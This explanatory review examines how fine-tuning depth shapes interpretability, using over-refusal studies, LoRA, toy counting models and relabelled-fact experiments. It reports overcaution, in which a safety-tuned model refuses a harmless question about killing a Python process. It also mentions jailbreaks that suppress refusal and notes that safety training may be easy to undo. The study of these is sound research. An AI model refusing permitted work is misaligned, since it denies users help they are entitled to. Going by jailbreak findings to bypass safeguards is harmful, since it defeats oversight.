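# How fine-tuning depth changes the interpretability of a pretrained model's decisions

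## What fine-tuning changes and what an explanation can get wrong

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually build it in two stages. Pretraining fits the network to an enormous body of general text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller body of material, chosen for a purpose such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, and produces a tuned model. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside these networks when they produce an output. For a tuned model, they have to separate what the network learned in pretraining from what fine-tuning changed, and a single decision can depend on both.

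In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's base Llama-2-7B model on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then asked it "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. The tuned model mistakenly refused, apologising and replying that it "cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities".

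The question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite of 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, which Röttger and colleagues blamed on an over-reliance on single words. Newer models do well enough that AIMS's *XSTest* page, which is hosted at Stanford and covers 81 models, marks the suite as saturated. The Python refusal is still a useful example because it is simple enough to analyze in detail.

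Pretraining may have supplied part of that apology. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It never refused the Python question in eight attempts. But it refused 56% of the unsafe prompts without any safety tuning, and when they started its reply with "I'm sorry", it refused 89% of the safe prompts. Some of that 89% may be an artefact, because the supplied apology was included in the text the classifier graded. Still, the model's pretraining data contains refusals written in the style of a chat assistant, so it had examples to learn from. The same may not be true of Llama-2-7B, which is older and whose training data Meta has not published.

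The tuning seems to have added a link between certain words and the apology. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. When those responses opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. With the reason alone, it complied with 71%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every safety response also lowered compliance, to 44%, so part of the effect comes from having any stock opening. Kim and Kim then put the apology only in front of responses to requests containing "kill", about 51 of the 256. Compliance with harmless "kill" questions fell from 82% to 76%. That difference of three questions out of fifty is weak evidence, but parallel runs with "drug", "steal" and "shoot" showed larger drops on questions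 containing the targeted word. In a fifth run, on "money", most of the drop also appeared when the apology targeted other words.

Lack of knowledge does not explain the refusal either. When Si and colleagues added a short reflection before each refusal in the training data, the same base model described the Python question as being about programming and answered it. The 200 harmful requests in that data probably did not teach it what a Python process is, so it likely knew already.

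### Training methods

Pretraining adjusts all of a network's weights to raise the probability of each next token given the text before it. The corpus can run to tens of trillions of tokens, according to Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective and changes the data. For a prompt x and a desired response y, it maximises

Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

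the summed log-probability of the response's tokens. This is training by imitation, and it produced the Python refusal.

Preference training works from judgements about which responses are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward responses that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here over next tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. Given a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

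−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺|x)/P_ref(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

where P_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely the tuned model stays tied to that copy. A related method, ORPO, adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no frozen copy. Reinforcement learning can also take its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

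All of these set the objective. How freely the weights may move is a separate choice. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory and storage, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here W₀ is a pretrained matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training updates only A and B. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that sets the scale. B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the base model before the first training step.

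For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, B and A hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 values each, so LoRA trains 65,536 values. Full fine-tuning would train 16,777,216, or 256 times as many. The general count for LoRA is r(d + k), and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same example sizes. The update depends on at most eight independent directions in the matrix's input and changes its output along at most eight. If an input has no component along those input directions, the matrix produces the same output as before. Kim and Kim used a memory-saving variant of LoRA, so a low-rank update was enough to create their link between a word and an apology.

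### Present or used

Each token has a vector of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Nuti and colleagues write this as xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ, l), where f is the output of layer l. The running total is called the residual stream. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in the residual stream, usually as a direction. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. For example, *Risk and Refusal* (2026) summarises earlier work in which removing the "refusal direction" suppresses refusal in many chat models and adding it induces refusal.

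Information can be present in these vectors without affecting the output. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes a case that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025. They read a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training), the refusal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained in the activations. Anyone who looked only for that signal would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

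The standard tools differ in whether they can show that a model uses the information it contains. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. High accuracy shows that the information is present but gives no evidence that the model uses it, because the classifier is not part of the network and may rely on information that later layers ignore.

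A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label a dictionary entry by looking at the texts that activate it. This too is evidence of presence, but it is somewhat indirect because the dictionary depends on how they trained the autoencoder.

Activation patching copies activations from one run, or one model, into another. Suppose a researcher copies the activations at "kill" from the question about a person into the run on the Python question, and the model then refuses to answer. Later layers must be using something in those activations, but the researcher still has to find out which features, because a whole activation carries many.

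In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations, or remove it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If adding the direction changes behaviour, later layers can use it. Removing it is the better test of whether a particular response depended on it, because adding enough of the direction may produce behaviour that it never caused in ordinary use.

### Four senses of depth

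Researchers describe fine-tuning as shallow or deep in at least four senses, often without saying which they mean. Depth can refer to which layers change, or to the size and rank of the weight update. It can also refer to how many tokens into a response the tuned model starts predicting much the same continuation as the base model. Finally, it can refer to whether tuning replaces the computation learned in pretraining (deep) or reuses it (shallow).

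Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to add trainable low-rank matrices in every layer, so a LoRA update can be deep by location and shallow by rank. They also compared such an update with the pretrained weights of one attention matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. At rank 4, the pretrained matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the update's directions, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the pretrained matrix's own four strongest directions. The update therefore amplified directions that were already present but weak in the pretrained matrix, by a factor of about twenty. This suggests that an update can change every layer and still use existing features, though the comparison covers only the geometry of one matrix and does not show what those directions mean.

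Depth in the response can just as easily differ from the other kinds of depth. Wang and colleagues compared base Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths, giving both the same preceding text. The KL divergence between their next-token predictions peaked within the first two tokens of the response and stayed small afterwards. When the researchers supplied two suitable opening tokens to the base model, its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. A change that is shallow by this measure can therefore alter the whole answer, because everything that follows depends on how the answer begins. None of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B, so the result does not extend to every model.

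### Misattribution

An explanation misattributes a decision when it attributes to fine-tuning something the model learned in pretraining, or the reverse. Both errors are possible with the Python refusal. A researcher who studies only the tuned model might find a feature that responds to "kill" and report that safety tuning taught the model to detect violence. Another researcher who finds the same feature in the base model might conclude that pretraining had already produced the refusal, and overlook the link that fine-tuning added between the word and the apology.

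Comparing the two models reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that crosscoders, a popular tool for comparing a base model's internals with those of its tuned version (model diffing), labelled some concepts as exclusive to the chat model when the base model had them too. Comparing only outputs can lead to the opposite error of missing a change that fine-tuning made. Nuti and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can change the hidden states considerably without changing the next-token prediction, and the difference may appear only in later tokens.

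Several earlier studies proposed that fine-tuning mostly redirects what is already in the model, but Minder and colleagues judged in 2025 that conclusive evidence was still missing. Whether the proposal is right affects how developers should repair a model. If the fault in the Python case lies in the link that tuning created, developers can rewrite the safety responses, as Kim and Kim did. If they attribute the fault to the feature for violence and remove it, the model may also lose its ability to recognise requests that it should refuse. Where tuning has added only a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an unchanged capability, the old capability remains available.

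The cases in the following sections share a two-step test. The first step compares the tuned model with the base model by looking for the same feature in both on the same input. The input format needs some care because a base model has no built-in chat layout, so Wang and colleagues had to mark the speakers in plain text. The second step changes the feature, or the part of the computation that tuning altered, to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Nuti and colleagues combine the two steps in one procedure. They subtract the base layer's output from the tuned layer's output on the same input, then scale that difference up or down while the model runs.

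For the Python refusal, suppose a direction for harm responds to "kill" in both the base and tuned versions of Llama. If adding it to a neutral question makes only the tuned model apologise, then tuning built the connection between the direction and refusal. If the base model apologises too, the connection existed before tuning, and tuning probably made it easier to trigger. If removing the direction from the tuned model leaves the refusal in place, the feature was present but something else caused the refusal.

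## Small models that kept their old skill after fine-tuning

For *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked mostly with very small models whose skills they had chosen themselves, so they knew what pretraining had supplied. In a model like Llama, researchers have to find the pretrained features before they can ask what fine-tuning did with them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left the old skill in place and added only what they called a wrapper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, cites the work as evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits, and infers that safety training may be easy to undo.

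### Capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide each input x into a part that names the task and a part x_d that holds the data. In "count the a's in abb", for example, the data is the string "abb". A model M with L layers has the capability f if, for every input that calls for f, a linear readout at some layer l gives the right answer:

Readₗ(M(x)) = f(x_d), for some l ≤ L.

By this definition, a model can have a capability and never show it in its output.

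Suppose fine-tuning finds a transformation g such that g(f(x_d)) is correct on every example in the tuning data. The capability f is strongly relevant to the new task if g(f(x_d)) is also correct on the whole range of inputs from which those examples came, and only weakly relevant if it fails on some of them. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, the ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant. The ability to spot negative words is weakly relevant, because it works on many reviews but fails on one that begins "The movie was definitely not bad" and then praises the plot.

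When a capability was only weakly relevant, the researchers could often trace g to a few neurons or layers in the second half of the network, and they call such a localized g a wrapper.

### Counting letters

The main experiment used a transformer with about three million parameters, pretrained on five kinds of exercise about strings of the letters a, b and c. One kind was counting how often a given letter occurs in the last forty positions. In one version, 99.9% of the counting exercises were about a and 0.1% were about b. After pretraining, this model counted a's correctly every time and b's correctly 27% of the time.

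They then fine-tuned the model to count b, on strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get the right answer on such strings by counting b, or by continuing to count a and adding one. On "abb", both methods give 2. On "aab", which breaks the rule, the second method gives 3, while the true answer is 1.

After 10,000 fine-tuning steps at a moderate learning rate (the size of each training update), the model scored 100% on new strings that followed the rule and 0% on strings that broke it. Random guessing would probably have gotten a few of those strings right, so the zero suggests that the model was consistently answering with one more than the count of a.

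Checking an explanation only against the tuning data would not reveal this. Every string in that data has exactly one more b than a. A probe trained to read the count of b from the model's activations would succeed. Activation patching between two of these strings would not separate the two counts either, because any swap that changed the count of b would change the count of a by the same amount. A researcher could get clean results from both checks and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model to count b, when the model relies mostly on a skill from pretraining. To find the error, the researcher would need strings like "aab", or pairs of strings in which only one of the two counts changes.

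The model's accuracy on rule-breaking strings rose from 0% to 86% when 20% of the tuning strings broke the rule, and to 98% when half of them did. More practice with b in pretraining also helped, but only partly. One model had seen b in 30% of its counting exercises and could count it almost perfectly before fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps on strings that all followed the rule, its accuracy on strings that broke it had fallen to 20%.

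### Four tests for the old skill

The model pretrained mostly on counting the letter "a" appeared to lose that skill, as its accuracy fell from 100% to under 1% within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used four methods to test whether the skill was still there.

The researchers began by deleting neurons. For each weight w, they multiplied w by the gradient of the loss on the old task, ∂Loss/∂w. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂Loss/∂w, so removing the weights with the largest products should help the old task most. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a, and accuracy on the new task fell as it returned. In a second model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a by more than 60 percentage points. That model still gave a range of answers after the deletion, so it had not simply settled on one common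 number. It is hard to see how so few deletions could restore a skill that training had erased, even though a search that uses the old task's own loss will tend to find something that helps.

Similarly, a linear probe could read the count of a from the tuned model's middle layers about as well as from the pretrained model's. The researchers tested the probe on strings that broke the rule, so it could not have succeeded by reading the count of b and subtracting one. The probe's accuracy dropped only when they combined the higher of two learning rates with little pretraining on b.

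The third test used a model built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program counted a's, so the researchers knew exactly how the model worked before fine-tuning. Its attention, the mechanism by which one position in a transformer takes in information from others, went only to the a's. After fine-tuning on strings that followed the rule, the attention still went to the a's, even though the model now counted b's correctly in such strings.

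Finally, they trained the tuned models on the original task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. A skill that is still there should come back faster than a new one can form. Models with plenty of pretraining on b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b and then taught to count a, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The models with little pretraining on b best fit the idea of a wrapper, but they recovered only about one and a half times as fast as the comparison model, so relearning speed is weaker evidence than the deletions.

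The researchers also tried to remove the skill deliberately, by training a model to give the count of b whenever it was asked to count a. The skill came back about as quickly as before. To imitate a jailbreak, they pretrained a model with several symbols that all meant "count", then fine-tuned it to count b using only one of them. The model could no longer count a when given that symbol, but it still did so perfectly with the others, provided pretraining had included enough examples of counting b.

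### Stories without twists

To see whether the same holds for something closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story is labeled with features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a plot twist, and the models learned to write stories with the requested features. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing twists. In all three, they removed every story with a twist from the data. In the second, they also attached the "twist" label to stories without one, and in the third, to stories with foreshadowing. Finally, they retrained these models on stories with twists, along with a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

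After 30 steps of retraining, the tuned models put a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, depending on the model, compared with 31% for the control. Part of this gap existed before retraining, because several of the tuned models had never really stopped writing twists. The tuned models' starting rates ranged from 12% to 69%, while the control's was 12%. The fairest comparison is between the control and the two tuned models that also started at 12%, which reached 56% and 44%.

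The samples may also have been small. All but one of the percentages match a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests that each could come from as few as sixteen stories. If so, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. The training loss is better evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps the tuned models reached a loss that the control never did. Probes for twists also lost very little accuracy after fine-tuning, especially at the lower learning rate.

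### When the old skill does not survive

The wrapper result depends on how strong the fine-tuning is and whether the data contains a shortcut. The model built with Tracr shows both effects. The table gives its accuracy at counting b on strings that break the rule, which shows whether it learned to count b.

| Learning rate | No tuning strings follow the rule | Half do | 90% do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
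| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 95.9% | 39.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

When every string followed the rule, the model failed to learn to count b at any learning rate, as expected, because adding one to the count of a gave the same answer. When 90% followed it, the model learned to count b perfectly at a learning rate of 0.1 but hardly at all at 0.001.

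Learning the new skill did not always destroy the old one. At a learning rate of 0.01 and with no shortcut in the data, the model began attending to the b's but kept attending to the a's, and reverse fine-tuning could still revive its old skill, which it could not do at a learning rate of 0.1. Both models had learned something new, so neither was just the old skill with a wrapper around it.

A high learning rate can also damage a skill that the new task needs. Jain and colleagues compiled a second program into a model that sorts the letters of a string in one layer and picks out the fifth largest in a later layer. They then fine-tuned the model to pick a different position in the order, for which sorting is just as useful. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step, changed only the step that picks the letter, and reached 91% accuracy. At 0.001, training damaged the sorting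 step and accuracy was 29%. At 0.1, the sorting step was also damaged but accuracy was 99%, so the model had presumably found another method.

### From toy models to language models

These models differ from a chat model in ways that make a clean result more likely. They have only a few skills, perform them almost perfectly, and are given a special symbol that indicates which one to use. Jain and colleagues do not expect every capability of a real model to fit their definition so neatly. Later work supports the general idea but shows that the old skill may eventually disappear, or may never have been there.

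In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, deleted half of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on strings that used only the remaining half. The models soon stopped producing strings that used the deleted rules, but when such a rule appeared in the preceding text, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

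The researchers attribute the slow loss to random noise in the weight updates. With the optimiser they used, each update changes a weight by roughly η, the learning rate. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if every update pushes it in the same direction, but only about η√t if the directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. With a learning rate ten times lower, the old behaviour should take ten times as long to disappear and the underlying representation a hundred times as long. Their measurements at three learning rates fit both predictions. This may partly explain why low learning rates preserved old skills so well in the counting models.

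Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representation of French text deteriorated only after that. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced the language before the deterioration began, but relearned it much more slowly if they waited. In two larger models trained to write code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar separation only in some cases. A wrapper may therefore be a stage that fine-tuning passes through, and finding the old skill after 1,000 steps does not show that it will still be there after a million.

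Some evidence from larger models also suggests that adapted models still depend on the parameters they used before. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, located the parameters that three instruction-tuned models relied on for coding, then adapted the models with LoRA or compressed them. A second search found a substantially different set of parameters, but deleting the original set still removed nearly all coding ability in almost every condition.

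Skills learned in fine-tuning seem more fragile than those learned in pretraining. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on new facts hardly affected skills that models already had after pretraining, but lowered their scores on one instruction-following test by about 8 to 15 points. Across tasks, the more a skill had improved after pretraining, the more of it the models lost, with a correlation of about 0.9. We would expect this if later training mostly adds wrappers, but the correlation could also arise because skills that had improved more also had more to lose.

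The wrapper account explains less when the base model is bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies mostly chose tasks the pretrained model could already do, which made them likely to find old mechanisms at work. They used arithmetic and other maths problems on which their base models did poorly. Before and after fine-tuning, they identified the circuit for each task, meaning the components that matter most to the answer and the connections between them. The components mostly stayed the same, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components, mainly in the middle layers. Fine-tuning therefore did more than add a wrapper, but it still reused most of the existing components.

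### How short a program can adapt a model

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a broader version of the same idea. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which format to use. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

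Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

C(T_δ) is the same quantity without access to the model. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would need to be very long, because it would have to interpret English. If it could call a pretrained model, it might need only a few instructions.

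The programs are of three kinds. The first contains a compressed prompt for the model. The second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The third contains the trained weights of an adapter such as LoRA. A program's length includes its Python script but not standard software libraries.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 3% and 30% without help. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which were the script itself, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78%. On a test of instruction following, all the models reached their best scores with programs of about 1.25 megabytes.

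SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, needed a much longer program, about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58%. After its developers' own post-training (all the tuning that follows pretraining), it scored up to 83%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The post-training data included material from GSM8K, which may explain part of that change.

All of these sizes are upper limits. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so a shorter one may always exist. For example, 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the space needed to store every weight of SmolLM3 at 16 bits each. The best method the researchers found was to save a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, so the figure does not measure how much new information fine-tuning added.

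Program sizes are also weak evidence of mechanism. A program that contains a few kilobytes of examples and trains the model on them may change every weight, and it may keep or replace the old computation. In the counting experiment, a short list of strings could teach the model to add one to its count of a. A list of about the same length, without the shortcut and with a higher learning rate, could teach it to count b instead. The two programs would be nearly equal in length, but only the first would produce a wrapper.

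Program length and linear readout can also give different results when used to measure what a model has learned. In 2025 Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's output layer was enough to bring it out, and concluded that reasoning requires more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict superficiality to knowledge that a linear layer can extract. Jain and colleagues also restrict their definition of a capability to what a linear layer can extract. A skill that a short prompt brings out but no linear probe can find would count as easy to reach by program length but absent by linear readout.

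A small change also doesn't have to be near the end of the network. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well six base models and their post-trained versions could tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in both versions, and post-training changed the models' representation of the texts very little. It did change how the models used that information in their answers, which on average became worse. This is broadly what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But when Laubrock took Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, and replaced only the first eight layers of the base version with the tuned ones, the combined model lost the base model's modest ability to tell the texts apart. Its answers tended to be the reverse of the correct ones, more so than those of either original version, so some of the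 effect may come from joining two different models. Even so, the early layers clearly mattered, whereas the wrappers in the counting models were mostly in the second half of the network.

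## Relabelled facts: what happens when every weight is updated

Jain and colleagues could recognise an old skill in a tuned model because they had put it there. Researchers can choose what an ordinary language model learns in fine-tuning, but usually not in pretraining. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught models invented facts that followed the pattern of facts the models already knew. They updated every weight and then checked whether the models could extend the invented facts to new cases.

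### From Paris to Munich

The experiment starts with a relation that a model has already learned, such as the one between a place and its continent. Each answer gets a random new label. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", then Paris goes with crab and Tokyo with zebra. The training sentences present these pairings as details from an invented novel in which each place has an animal emblem. For example, the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences don't mention continents.

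Munich does not appear in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the researchers ask the model for Munich's animal in a sentence worded differently from those used in training. If the model answers "crab", the contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning are unusually easy to separate. The model must have learned to link Europe with crabs during fine-tuning, because the label is random, but it must have learned that Munich belongs with Paris during pretraining.

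Mehri and Schütze compare three measures. Recall is the starting model's accuracy on the original relation. Given "Paris is located in", the model is right if it scores "Europe" above every other continent. Generalization is the tuned model's accuracy on the new relation, for places left out of training. Both measures consider only the relation's possible answers and weight each answer equally, so a continent with many places does not dominate the score.

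Pre-linearity measures how easily a linear probe can read the original answer from the starting model. The probe takes the activation at the last token of "Paris", compresses it to a vector z of 16 numbers, and predicts a continent from

softmax(Wz + b),

where W and b come from training and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The researchers train the probe on some places and test it on others, and they choose the layer without using the test places. Finally, they subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

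A relation can score high on Recall and low on Pre-linearity. The model then names the right continent when asked, but the probe cannot sort the places by continent. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support new learning of this kind and "inert" if the model can recall them but not use them in that learning.

### Which facts supported new learning

The researchers used eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as the one between a company and its headquarters city. Some models were base models and others had already gone through post-training. The training data repeated each new fact 80 times, in four wordings, and every tuned model got all its training examples right.

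Across the 70 relations, Pre-linearity correlated with Generalization at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. Recall correlated with Generalization less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. Other properties of a relation might have raised both Pre-linearity and Generalization, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for four of them: Recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the places or companies occur in a large pretraining corpus. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. When they controlled for Pre-linearity instead, the correlation between Recall and Generalization fell to 0.40 to 0.58.

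The choice of labels made little difference. On the smallest model, the researchers replaced the animals with words from thirteen other categories, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Earlier post-training also made little difference in the one model they tested both with and without it (0.90 and 0.87).

After full fine-tuning, the model answered every training example correctly even when the relation did not generalise, presumably because it had stored something close to a list. A researcher who tested only Paris, Tokyo and Italy would see the same correct answers whether the model was using its knowledge of continents or had memorised the animals one by one. The counting models posed the same problem.

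### Explaining one wrong answer

The tuned models made 37,571 errors on the held-out cases. Each label stands for one of the original answers, so the researchers could translate every error back into an original answer. For example, if "zebra" stands for Asia, a model that labels Munich "zebra" has in effect placed Munich in Asia.

They then asked what could have predicted that mistake. The candidates included the three answers the probe ranked highest for Munich and the three the starting model scored highest when asked where Munich is. They also considered the most common answer in the training data, the answer shared by most of the five nearest training examples, and the model's answer to the new question before tuning. If several candidates predicted the same wrong answer, they split the credit equally among them.

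Some matches will be coincidences. To estimate how many, Mehri and Schütze shuffled each tuned model's wrong answers among its errors. This keeps any general preference for certain labels but breaks the link between each wrong answer and the place it was given for.

| Candidate explanation | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Starting model's own top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |
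| Most common answer in training | 5.0% | 6.1% |

The probe accounts for nearly twice as many errors as the starting model's own answers, and its lead over the shuffled figure is three times as large. (Shuffling is not a fair test of the most common answer, which is the same for every place.)

When a tuned model labels Munich with the zebra, the error may come partly from pretraining, even if the starting model outputs "Europe" when prompted for Munich's location. If the probe ranks Asia first for Munich, pretraining may have already grouped Munich with Asia in the part of the representation that fine-tuning built on. Fine-tuning would then have added the link between Asia and the zebra. A researcher who relied on the starting model's output could therefore wrongly blame fine-tuning for the whole error.

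A match with the probe can suggest an explanation for a single error, though it can't confirm it. The probe's answers match about a fifth of the errors, and judging by the shuffled figure, about two in five of those matches could be coincidental.

### Why the correlation is not a causal proof

Mehri and Schütze compared relations that already differed in how linear they were, rather than changing a relation's linearity and measuring the effect. These relations may also differ in ways that the four controls do not capture.

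One possible confounder is that the probe and the tuned model learn nearly the same task. Both receive examples sorted into the same groups, and only the names of the groups differ. For instance, if the spelling of a town's name reveals its country's language, both could do well on new towns even if the tuned model ignored the directions that the probe reads. The error analysis makes this less likely, because it finds that the two agree on individual cases within a relation, but two learners can make the same mistake for different reasons.

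Intervening on the model would be a better test. Researchers could remove the directions for continents from the starting model's activations, keep them out during fine-tuning, and see whether Generalization falls. They could instead remove the directions from the tuned model. If it then stops giving Munich the label "crab" but still gives it to Paris, the model was using those directions to generalize and had memorised training examples such as Paris separately.

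The experiment also used only one training recipe, with a low peak learning rate of 0.00001. In the counting models, higher learning rates sometimes destroyed the old computation, so the dependence on pretrained structure might be weaker after tuning at a higher rate.

### Which layers change most

Full fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. Billa (2026) measured these differences in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, using 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models included several kinds of transformer and two models with other designs.

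Billa gave each model the same 290 inputs before and after fine-tuning and recorded its activations at seven depths. At each depth, the main measure of change was the Procrustes distance,

Δ = min_R ‖X − YR‖,

where X and Y hold the activations before and after tuning, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and R is any rotation or reflection. The distance is zero if tuning has only rotated or reflected the activations. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means that the activations changed more toward the output.

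The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs under ordinary training conditions, and in all 12 ordinary runs on larger models. Two of the five ordinary conditions allowed every weight to change, while the others used LoRA or froze some weights. Freezing the lower half of a network pushes change toward the output by design, but the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

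There are two mundane reasons to expect this. The later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger updates. Changes in the activations also accumulate, because each layer processes the output of earlier layers, so the activations might differ most at the end even if tuning altered every layer by the same amount.

To test the first reason, Billa equalised the updates. After each training step, the procedure rescaled every layer's update ΔW so that

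‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001,

where W is the layer's weights. This preserves the direction of each update but gives all layers the same relative step size. The table shows the slopes for models trained to predict the next token. In a sequential block, the attention part passes its output to the feed-forward part. In a parallel block, both parts read the same input and the model adds their outputs together.

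| Model | Block type | Ordinary slope | Slope with equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In the smallest Pythia model, the slope disappeared, so larger updates in the later layers seem to explain the slope there. In GPT-2 and the smaller OPT model, the slope became steeper. The difference between block types looked clear in the small models but reversed at about 1.3 billion parameters, where there was only one model of each type. With the SimCSE objective, which trains a model to tell sentences apart by their activations, the slope became flat or negative in all four small models in the table. Billa thinks this may be because the early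 layers receive almost no signal from this objective, so enlarging their updates mostly amplifies noise.

The general pattern is therefore robust, but it has no single cause. Billa trained only on Wikipedia text and did not test instruction tuning or RLHF, so the explanation could differ for a chat model.

### Why a layer profile does not locate a decision

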